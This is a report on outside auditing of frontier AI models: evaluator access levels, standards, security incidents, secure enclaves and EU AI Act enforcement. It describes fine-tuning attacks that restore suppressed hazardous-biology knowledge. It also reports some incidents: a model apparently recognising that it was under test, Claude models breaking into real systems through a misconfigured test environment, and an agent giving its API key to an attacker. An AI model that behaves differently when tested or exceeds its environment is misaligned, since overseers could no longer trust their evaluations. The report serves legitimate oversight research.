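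The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and used eight "unlearning" methods to suppress its knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions per method and added one model that another team had released, for a total of 65 models. Then they tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model by altering its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it.

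The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, on which guessing would score about 25%. The most successful unlearning method cut the score to 26%, and the best prompt attack raised it only to 28%. A tester limited to prompts could reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but the best tampering attack brought the score back to 66%.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. Researchers affiliated with the UK AI Security Institute also tried a prompt attack that they kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. The fine-tuning used only 16 training steps and 128 examples at most. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. One method mostly resisted fine-tuning,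 but it had damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently.

If anything, the comparison favored prompting, because two of the five prompt attacks used gradients to find their prompts, which a black-box tester couldn't do.

Che and colleagues fine-tuned the models on biology papers, so the models might have learned the answers afresh instead of recovering them. That could explain part of the gain, but one training step on 64 examples is very little training. A more serious problem is that an attacker who can only send prompts can't fine-tune the model, so the results overstate the danger from a closed model unless someone steals it. Che and colleagues regard this as an advantage, comparing it to designing a building for several times the load it will carry, but a company deciding whether to delay a release may see it as a false alarm.

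All 65 models also came from one small model, and Che and colleagues warn that other models may behave differently. They ran a similar experiment on nine models, most trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompting, but with so few models they couldn't tell whether success with one reliably predicts success with the other.

### When black-box access is enough

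*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries give concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, whatever its internal design. They are also easy to repeat and carry less risk than deeper access. The paper says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only if the company connects the tester to the system customers use and the model behaves the same way for testers as for customers. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs deeper access.

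Prompts alone are enough to prove that a particular failure exists. They are also enough to measure average behaviour, as in the fairness experiment by Goyal and colleagues, where extra queries helped more than deeper access. A black-box test may even be the better way to find out how a finished product treats its users, because it includes the filters, instructions and tools that users encounter.

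Prompting is also stronger than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper might suggest. They accept that some black-box attacks on language models compete well with white-box ones, and that some of the most effective attacks are prompts that people wrote by hand. In the experiment by Che and colleagues, the UK institute's secret prompt attack beat fine-tuning on five models.

How much access a tester needs also depends on what the company wants from the test. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists confirming a company's safety claims as one use of outside assessment. To confirm one test result, an outsider probably needs the company's prompts and scoring rules more than the model's weights.

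Companies have an interest in limiting what outside testers can access. Casper and colleagues cite Google's 2021 lobbying on the EU's AI Act, in which the company said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

### AL1, AL2 and AL3

Outside testers who need to do more than prompt a model have to specify what access they want. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the options by access to the model, information about the model, and time. It combines these into three Access Levels for testing a single model, which are separate from the AAL-1 to AAL-4 scale for auditing companies.

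| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model access | Queries, chain of thought, versions from during training, a version without refusals, filters on or off | Output probabilities, sampling settings, filter responses, fine-tuning on the tester's data | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the tester specifies, direct access to the filters |
| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training, the model's standing instructions, statements about internal tests, design and performance of filters | Methods of internal tests, settings for tools and data access | Detailed contents of datasets, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
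| Time | At least 20 business days | No change | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and new models with low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test results |

AL1 gives testers more access than the term "black-box" suggests. They get a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, and they can switch off the filters. This largely addresses the complaint that black-box testers can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer.

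Researchers also draw the boundaries between black, grey and white in different places. Charnock and colleagues count the chain of thought as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. Casper and colleagues put fine-tuning under white-box access, but AL2, which is supposed to be grey-box, includes it. Readers therefore learn very little from a test report that mentions only "grey-box access". Listing what the testers could do would be more useful, and Casper and colleagues ask for this kind of disclosure.

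Information about the model helps testers interpret their results. If a model doesn't answer a dangerous question, its standing instructions can show whether it lacks the knowledge or was told not to answer. Full records of internal tests can show whether the company reported only results with the safeguards on, which would understate how dangerous the model would be if someone got past them.

Time limits how much of their access testers can use. Charnock and colleagues think that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or repeat those that went wrong. Longer tests take more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model, so that the released version differs from the one the testers examined.

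More of one kind of access can partly compensate for less of another. For example, seeing output probabilities reduces the number of samples a tester needs, which helps when time is short. But Charnock and colleagues don't think the kinds of access are interchangeable. A tester with the full training data may still miss a backdoor that would be easier to find with white-box access, and a tester with one week won't have time to read thousands of pages of documentation.

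### Matching the levels to the EU Code

The levels are also an attempt to interpret the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. It allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively.

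Charnock and colleagues build the case for AL1 from several parts of the Code. Under one provision, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and testing methods. Another requires companies to give outsiders who monitor a model after its release access to its chain of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues infer that testers should get the same access before release, because the costs and security risks are similar.

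For AL2, they rely on a requirement that evaluators check whether safeguards hold up under attack, which may require fine-tuning. They also cite precedents from OpenAI, which had offered fine-tuning and output probabilities, and from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had given British and American government testers several versions of their safeguards along with documented weaknesses. They classify AL3 as "more innovative" because outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

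The match is only the paper's interpretation, and the paper acknowledges that the Code leaves room for disagreement. Some of the precedents are also weak. The OpenAI examples come from the company's developer documentation, which doesn't show that outside testers got the same access to an unreleased model.

Defining "best practice" by what companies already do can also keep the standard low if they all give testers little access. Charnock and colleagues partly avoid this problem by relying on the Code's own figure of 20 business days, which is much longer than some testers have had. They add that following best practice, or even the state of the art, isn't necessarily enough to comply.

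### What testers get before a release

Tests of some 2025 models fell short even of AL1, which calls for at least four working weeks with a model. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had at most a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside testers also had one week with the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.

The Sonnet 4.5 test shows why time matters. The model showed low rates of deception, but Apollo was concerned that it might have recognised it was being tested. Testers would have to design new tests or examine the model's internals to investigate this, and a week is very short for either.

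When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it could read the model's chain of thought, which was an improvement on many earlier tests. But it received only a statement that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's own test results. Charnock and colleagues class such yes-or-no statements as minimal disclosure. The tester learns whether the company admits to a conflict but can't check the comparison.

As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given outside testers more than 20 business days to test a model, or that had disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires. They relied on public information, so they may have missed private arrangements.

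METR had four weeks for its company assessments in early 2026, which equals the Code's 20 business days, but those assessments weren't pre-release tests of a single model. AVERI's August test of a Google model lacked full white-box access because the weights were hidden.

Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. Existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle the security risks, and several parts of AL2 resemble features that developers have already sold to customers. The four weeks may be harder to get because they conflict with release dates.

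### AEF-1, a minimum standard for outside evaluators

AEF-1, the "bronze standard" that AVERI staff helped write, sets minimum conditions that could replace one-off negotiations between testers and companies. Conrad Stosz and 25 co-authors wrote it for the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. The forum published it on December 4, 2025. Transluce's Governance page describes it as a standard and a checklist. Transluce, which tests AI models itself, founded and chairs the forum.

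According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's other founding members include METR, RAND, SecureBio and AVERI, and the European AI Office, a regulator, has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. The endorsement does not by itself oblige any AI company to meet the standard's conditions.

AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues), so the amount of access depends on what the evaluator is trying to find out. The standard also recommends that evaluators get the model's standing instructions, information about its training, earlier internal test results and known weaknesses, where relevant. If users can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to do so too.

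This flexibility makes sense because prompting a model is enough for some tests and useless for others, but a company and an evaluator can disagree about what is "sufficient". Charnock and colleagues say that neither AEF-1 nor the EU Code explains concretely when each kind of access is necessary.

AEF-1's rules on independence have drawn sharper criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator must disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under test, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Donors to evaluators can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In a hypothetical example from Bak-Coleman, an evaluator has given his shares in an AI company to his sister, who offers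 him a lucrative job there while he is evaluating it.

Tighter rules, such as the waiting periods in AAL-2, could close most of these gaps. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not get access to the next model, and disclosure forms won't change that while companies choose who tests their models.

The AI Evaluator Forum set out stricter demands in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, on September 18, 2026, after Dario Amodei and other company leaders called for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The letter says that AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should have full editorial control over what they publish and should disclose their methods, findings, the nature of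 their access and the broader terms of the evaluation. The forum also asks companies to bring in several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

Publishing the terms would also let other people check whether an evaluation met the standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to real evaluation projects, but the contracts were confidential, so the researchers had to judge access and independence from signs in public documents.

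## Proposals for protecting confidential evidence shown to outsiders

AI companies object to giving auditors deep access mainly because their secrets could leak through the auditors. A thief with a copy of a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards and without paying to train it. Rivals could use a company's training methods to build a similar model, and details of the company's filters would help people get past them.

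Some of these secrets are easier to steal than others. The weights of a large model might take up two terabytes. If the company's systems let an auditor send out at most one gigabyte a day, copying the weights would take about five and a half years. But a useful training trick may fit in a sentence, which an auditor can remember. Technical limits can therefore do a lot to protect weights, while protecting know-how depends mostly on who the auditors are and what they have promised.

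### Evidence that secrets leak

In 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of its LLaMA model, including the weights, and the whole model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists this as an example of accidental exposure. It is the closest example on the list to a leak through an auditor, but auditors rarely need copies of the weights. The company can keep the weights on its own servers and run the auditor's code there, which Tlaie and Farrell call "de facto white-box" access.

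Most of the other examples involve employees, suppliers or customers. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the company's AI data centres. A contractor left a folder of instructions for fine-tuning Anthropic's models open to anyone. OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used distillation, copying abilities from OpenAI's models by querying them on a huge scale. This record doesn't show that auditors are safe, because there have been few of them and most have had access to little worth stealing.

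On August 31, 2026, METR (2026) published an account of two security incidents. In one, in March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had put the server behind a login, but a flaw in the app, which AI had written, silently disabled the login, and for several days anyone on the internet could get in. An attacker asked an agent for its API key, the code that lets software use a developer's models, and got it. Over the next three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice partly because its own tests use so much computing power that heavy traffic looked normal.

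In May, METR learned from a tip-off that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. They probed its public systems, tried to log in with stolen passwords, and attempted to phish its staff. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made it possible to query a database of unpublished test data. The database was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models, but METR had accidentally included some sensitive material, a category that covers outputs from private models and hidden chains of thought. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug.

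The March attacker got a key that worked only for public models. In May, anyone who found the bug could have reached some sensitive model outputs. The hackers had probed that part of the system, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or obtained any non-public data. METR believes that nobody accessed its most sensitive category of data, which includes information about model architectures, training, release dates and incidents inside AI companies. METR's list of data types does not include model weights. These findings come from METR and a security consultancy it hired. METR showed the post to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes afterward.

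The May incident gives companies a better argument against deep access than the March theft does, even though the theft cost more, because METR relies on keeping sensitive data separate from the rest and that separation failed. METR took the faulty service offline during the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. It has since hired a security lead, isolated its public applications from its internal systems, and added monitoring. Smaller evaluators may struggle to afford these measures.

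Outside testing can also do harm without any leak. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for a test, broke into real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured.

### The RUSI framework

RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, set up a taskforce on secure access to frontier AI. Hurel and her co-authors consulted 39 experts, mainly through three online workshops between October and December 2025. The participants included evaluators, security specialists, government officials and staff of frontier AI companies. Google supported the project. The resulting framework covers closed models and outside evaluators, but not access by regulators or law enforcement.

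The RUSI framework by Hurel and colleagues takes the labels AL1, AL2 and AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but changes what they mean, even though its first recommendation is that everyone use the same terms. Charnock and colleagues include the chain of thought and a version of the model without refusals in AL1. In the RUSI framework, AL1 is ordinary black-box access with basic documentation, and the raw chain of thought comes only at AL2. A company could therefore offer "AL1" and mean much less than the evaluator expects.

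The core of the framework is a matrix that sets eight kinds of access against eight security risks and rates most of the combinations low, medium or high. These are the high ratings:

| What the evaluator can reach | Risks rated high |
| --- | --- |
| The model's answers to queries | Getting past its safeguards |
| Weights and activations, to read | Theft of the model, accidental exposure |
| Weights and safety controls, to change | Tampering, getting past safeguards, use of the model to cause harm, access that outlasts the test |
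| Standing instructions and settings | None |
| Training data | Reconstruction of the company's methods, accidental exposure |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and systems | Access that outlasts the test |
| The servers that run the model | Stolen login details, access that outlasts the test |

The matrix is useful because it divides "deep access" into parts. An auditor who needs to see activations doesn't need the ability to change weights, which Hurel and colleagues consider the riskiest kind of access. But a high rating means that the access would be an attacker's main route, not that an attack is likely or would do much damage, so the leak of a test report and the theft of a model can get the same rating. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical.

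The proposals make companies responsible for the technical protections, such as hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically, and workspaces from which nobody can export data. Companies and evaluators share most of the procedural and contractual duties. They should screen staff, log sessions, report breaches, destroy data afterwards, and check the evaluator's security before access begins. Evaluators should request only the access the test requires. They would also have to tell the company about any dangerous capability they find within an agreed number of hours. In return, contracts could protect good-faith research from liability.

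Some of these protections could hinder an audit. The company would review the pattern of an evaluator's queries to catch attempts to reconstruct its methods, but this review could also show the company what the evaluator suspects. A strict ban on "distillation-style" logging could stop an evaluator from keeping the transcripts that support its findings. Hurel and colleagues don't explain how to distinguish that logging from keeping transcripts as evidence.

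In the framework, Hurel and colleagues ask less of governments. They want the EU, the UK, the US and others to coordinate their definitions and rules so that evaluators who work across borders don't face contradictory requirements. They also suggest inviting regulators to discussions about common standards. They want companies and evaluators to share information about security incidents, but haven't settled who would run such a scheme.

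The framework deliberately leaves "sufficient access" undefined. A company and an evaluator could agree on every rating in the matrix and still disagree about whether the evaluator should see the training data. The framework has no procedure for settling that dispute and assumes that a contract or memorandum between the two sides already sets the terms.

### The industry's own view

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) leaves that decision with the developer. Companies bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and should give them only the information they need.

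The report describes three jobs for outside assessors. In confirmation, they check the company's own work by rerunning its tests, examining whether the tests measure the right thing, or judging whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. For example, a biologist might ask whether a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon. In robustness work, assessors choose their own methods and try to break the safeguards. In supplementation, they lend the company expertise or staff it lacks, which is closer to consulting than auditing.

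The Frontier Model Forum notes that reviewing documents shows how safeguards are supposed to work but reveals little about how they perform under stress. It says rerunning tests is especially helpful when results are surprising or a model falls just short of a danger threshold. But rerunning a test may be infeasible if the technique would reveal company secrets, so confidentiality could prevent this check in the cases where it would help most.

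The minimum-information rule works reasonably well for a narrow question, such as whether one test score is correct, but badly for an auditor looking for something the company left out, because nobody can say in advance which records will reveal it. Brundage and colleagues reverse the rule at AAL-3, where everything is in scope by default.

The Forum and the RUSI paper both call for evaluators to show that they can protect secrets before they receive any. That is reasonable after METR's experience, but a company that judges an evaluator's security itself could use the check to turn away a critic. Tlaie and Farrell suggest that national bodies, such as AI safety institutes, certify or accredit evaluators, which would take the decision away from the company.

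### Reading rooms, monitored devices and clean teams

A reading room keeps the evidence on the company's premises. Lawyers in American patent cases use a version of this to inspect an opponent's source code. The owner puts the code on an offline computer in a locked room. The other side's experts leave their phones outside and can take away only notes and a limited number of printed pages. An AI auditor could read training records or incident reports in the same way.

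This suits documents better than models. Testing a frontier model takes far more computing power than one isolated machine has, so the auditor would need a terminal connected to the company's servers. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but considered it unfeasible at the time. A year later, OpenAI let the investigators of the Hugging Face attack work in its offices.

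Monitored devices let the auditor work off-site. The company issues a locked-down laptop that blocks copying and USB sticks and records every file the auditor opens. If a document leaks, the log shows who opened it. But the company can also see from the log which files interested the auditor, and a dishonest company could use this to prepare its answers. An independent custodian could hold the log and release it only after a suspected leak.

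Giving auditors employee accounts raises the same problem. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic has given METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems. This access lets auditors follow up on what they find without requesting each document. But companies usually log what their employees open, so auditors would want an agreement about who may read those logs.

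Clean teams come from company mergers. Competitors planning to merge generally can't show each other their current prices before the deal closes, so they appoint a small group, often outside lawyers and consultants, to see both sets of figures. The group gives each company only combined or anonymised results. Its members sign confidentiality agreements and may have to stay out of certain jobs for a time.

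A clean team could read one AI company's training methods and tell everyone else only whether they bear on a safety claim. This is one of the few ways to protect know-how, because it controls what people do with knowledge they already have. However, readers must trust the team's judgement without seeing the evidence. Restrictions on team members' later jobs could also be hard to accept in such a small field, where many evaluators might want to work for an AI company.

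### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave lets two parties run a test together without showing each other the model or the questions. Normally, whoever controls a server can read everything on it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the prompts, answers and weights sit unencrypted in memory while a model runs. An enclave keeps them encrypted even then. In a process called attestation, its hardware also signs a record of the software it has loaded, so each side can check that nobody has swapped the program.

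OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this out in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the steps:

1. Each side puts its secret, the model or the test questions, on its own server, along with a fake version that has the same format.
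2. A researcher writes the test code using only the fakes.
3. Both sides read the code, agree who will receive the results, check the attestation, and sign their approval.
4. The real model and questions travel to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave runs the approved code, sends out the results, and shuts down.

The pilot was very small and used no confidential material. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes, but moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds of that. The participants spent the rest writing the code and agreeing to it, even though they were all on the same call.

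Testers have since used the technology with real secrets. AVERI's August 2026 test of a small Google model used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a benchmarking group, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the enclave hid both the prompts and the model's responses from Google. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) acknowledge in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google had previously relied on contracts and a promise not to log prompts.

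This method hides the evaluators' questions from the company, which a reading room can't do, so the company can't train its next model to pass them. The protection slows computation by less than 5%, according to Trask and colleagues. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on similar evaluations to inform voluntary standards.

An enclave is much less useful for open-ended investigation. Both sides must approve the code before it runs, but an investigator's next question usually depends on the last answer. If each of 50 follow-up questions took as long to approve as the one in the 2024 pilot, the approvals alone would take more than 22 hours. The parties could approve a broad set of queries in advance, but the broader the set, the more confidential information the investigator could extract.

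Attestation proves which software ran, but it can't show that the company supplied the right model. The auditor still needs a way to check that the weights in the enclave match the ones customers use. Both sides also have to trust the hardware and whoever checks the attestation. In August the enclave ran on Google's own cloud, so a suspicious auditor would want someone other than Google to do that check. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves, for instance by inferring secrets from how a chip behaves. Trask and colleagues warn that with large models, the timing of messages between many chips could also reveal how a model works.

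### Holding evidence from several companies

Reading rooms and monitored devices are designed to protect one owner's secrets. An investigator who visited two companies' reading rooms would be unable to compare notes from the first with files in the second, because the rules would not let the notes leave the first room. A laptop monitored by one company is unsuitable for another company's records, since the first company could see them.

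A clean team can hold evidence from several companies at once, as clean teams already do for merging companies. Suppose an AI agent built by one company attacks another company. The team could compare the developer's transcripts with the victim's server logs, work out which actions caused which damage, and report the sequence of events without giving either company the other's files. Every company would have to accept the same people and agree on what they may report. The team would also be a more attractive target than any auditor holding only one company's evidence, so it would need better security than METR had in the spring of 2026.

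An enclave could do the narrower part of this job. Trask and colleagues note that a third party can host one without anyone having to trust the host. Two companies could load their logs and approve a program that reports only the matches, such as connections that appear in both logs at the same second. The published pilots didn't attempt this. Each test combined one company's model with one evaluator's questions. An enclave also can't detect whether a company deleted important lines before loading its logs, so someone would still have to check the records where each company keeps them.

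## European Union rules on outside evaluation and regulators' access

Clean teams and secure enclaves are useful once a company has agreed to share its evidence, but the European Union can sometimes compel access. Its AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, demand documents from AI developers and test their models. A voluntary code of practice also commits developers who sign it to bringing in independent evaluators before a major release.

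Evaluators working under the Code see the evidence the company gives them. The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models and can get a company fined for refusing to answer its questions, but it has to protect the confidential information it receives.

### What outside evaluators get under the Code

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's lead drafters say they wrote it assuming it would cover only 5 to 15 companies.

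A company that has signed must carry out a full risk assessment at least before it puts such a model on the market. Independent outside evaluators must run tests in addition to the company's own. Article 55 of the Act requires companies to test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, but doesn't require outsiders to do it.

The Code promises outside evaluators "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". It spells this out in the same list it uses for the company's own test teams:

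- **Access:** the model and, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients, raw output scores and chain of thought, along with the version that has the fewest safeguards.
- **Information:** the model's standing instructions, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results, as appropriate for the risk and the method.
- **Time:** enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, with at least 20 business days given as suitable in most cases.
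- **Other resources:** enough computing power, staff and engineering support, including help to find bugs that make a model look less capable than it is.

This list is generous, but how much of it an evaluator gets depends on the words "adequate" and "appropriate". Of the two, the Code's glossary defines only "appropriate", as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three terms to AL1, AL2 and AL3.

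Suppose a company thinks prompts are enough to test whether knowledge of dangerous biology has been removed from its model, but the outside evaluator wants to fine-tune the model. Experiments by Che and colleagues support the evaluator's position, but the Code has no procedure for settling the disagreement before release. The AI Office can examine it afterwards, because the company must report what access and resources its outside evaluators had. The company can also arrange for the evaluators to report this directly.

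The Code protects evaluators from being watched. A company may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without their permission.

All of this concerns tests of a model. The list doesn't include board minutes, decision logs or staff interviews, which an AAL-2 auditor would expect. The Code mentions third-party auditors only as one of the bodies that a company might give some responsibility for checking its risk management, "if available".

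It could also let a company skip outside evaluation for a model that only its own staff use, because the full assessment is due "at least before placing the model on the market". Companies must run lighter tests throughout a model's development, but those don't have to involve outsiders.

### When a company can skip the evaluators

A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

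This exception makes sense for small updates and cheap models, and a model that sets new records on dangerous tasks wouldn't qualify. But the reference model may be one that no outsider tested. Any model released before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference, as long as the company knows it well enough and has no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The company makes the comparison itself, using benchmarks that may be "light-weight" and could easily miss a change in how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring. The AI Office receives the company's justification, but the public may not see it.

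The other exception applies when a company can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It can then proceed without them but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't specify how much weight to give that uncertainty. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so companies may sometimes have real difficulty finding them.

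Evaluators must have expertise in the risk, adequate information security and an agreement to protect confidential information. They must also have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. The Code doesn't limit how much of an evaluator's income may come from one company, so it is unclear when a client's payments create dependence. The company chooses the evaluator and must explain the choice to the AI Office.

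### Publishing the results

Evaluators' right to publish is clearer after a model's release than before it. Once a model is on the market, the company must give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the most capable released version, its chain of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The "similarly safe" exception also applies here. The company selects the evaluators using criteria it must publish.

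These evaluators can publish what they find. If they follow the company's disclosure procedure, the company can't delay publication more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in rare cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. It also can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules of conduct.

The Code sets no such deadline for evaluations before release. The company must give the AI Office any available reports from those evaluators, while respecting confidentiality agreements and letting the evaluators control publication. A contract could still prevent an evaluator from telling customers about a problem in the weeks before a launch, when a warning would be most useful.

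The company publishes a summary of its risk assessment only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

The AI Office gets much more. By the time a model goes on sale, the company must send the office a Model Report, with no redactions except those required by national security law. The office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the company sends an interim report. The Model Report must include all test results that matter for understanding the risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If one run in a hundred shows a problem, five random runs have only about a 5% chance of including one that does. The company must also supply any individual runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can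 ask for more random samples.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the 21 don't build frontier models. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that matters for outside evaluation.

Meta declined to sign the code of practice, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are also missing from the list of signatories. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU, but they have to show their compliance in some other way. Since Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators, such a company could argue that its own tests are good enough.

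Signing the Code doesn't prove compliance either. According to its opening section, even following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has met its obligations under the Act.

### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 88, as reproduced in *EU AI Act*, only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models, although national authorities can ask it to step in. Its powers range from a request for documents to a recall of the model, and it doesn't have to use all of them in a given case.

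1. **Informal talks.** The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first choice. It may use its formal powers when these talks are not sufficient.
2. **A request for information (Article 91).** The Commission can ask for the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and for any other information it needs to check compliance. The request states its legal basis and purpose, what the company must supply, and by when.
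3. **An evaluation of the model (Article 92).** The AI Office first consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then evaluate a model if the answers under Article 91 were insufficient to judge compliance, or in order to investigate systemic risks. A warning from the Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, is one possible trigger.
4. **An order (Article 93).** The Commission can require a company to meet its obligations or reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled.
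5. **A fine (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules, refusing access to a model, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. For a company with €50 billion in yearly sales, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. A voluntary auditor has no comparable power. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount, according to *Article 101*.

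Article 92 is the closest EU law comes to giving an outside auditor compulsory access to a frontier model. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf, and can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", according to the text reproduced by Better Regulation. The request must give reasons, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.

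A later regulation adds detail on how companies must provide access and how the Commission selects experts. It has been in force since August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the draft listed source code, model weights and the infrastructure hosting the model among the things the Commission could ask for. Under the draft, each decision would have to specify the technical means and conditions of access, so a company could no longer satisfy a demand for "access" by giving experts an ordinary customer account.

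These experts would work for the Commission, which decides what they examine. Articles 91 and 92 give them no right to publish their findings and do not expressly allow them to interview a company's staff. They could therefore have the model's weights but be unable to ask an engineer why a safeguard was switched off.

### What is in force in December 2026

The obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. For models already on the market when the obligations began, enforcement starts on August 2, 2027, according to Portugal Global.

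The law firm Cooley reports that the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026. The amendments delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2, 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2, 2028. The delay did not affect the powers over general-purpose models, and the AI Office announced the start of enforcement on schedule in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

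Three weeks later, on August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, each titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions about their obligations under Article 55. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 companies received requests, mainly ones that weren't already in informal contact with the office.

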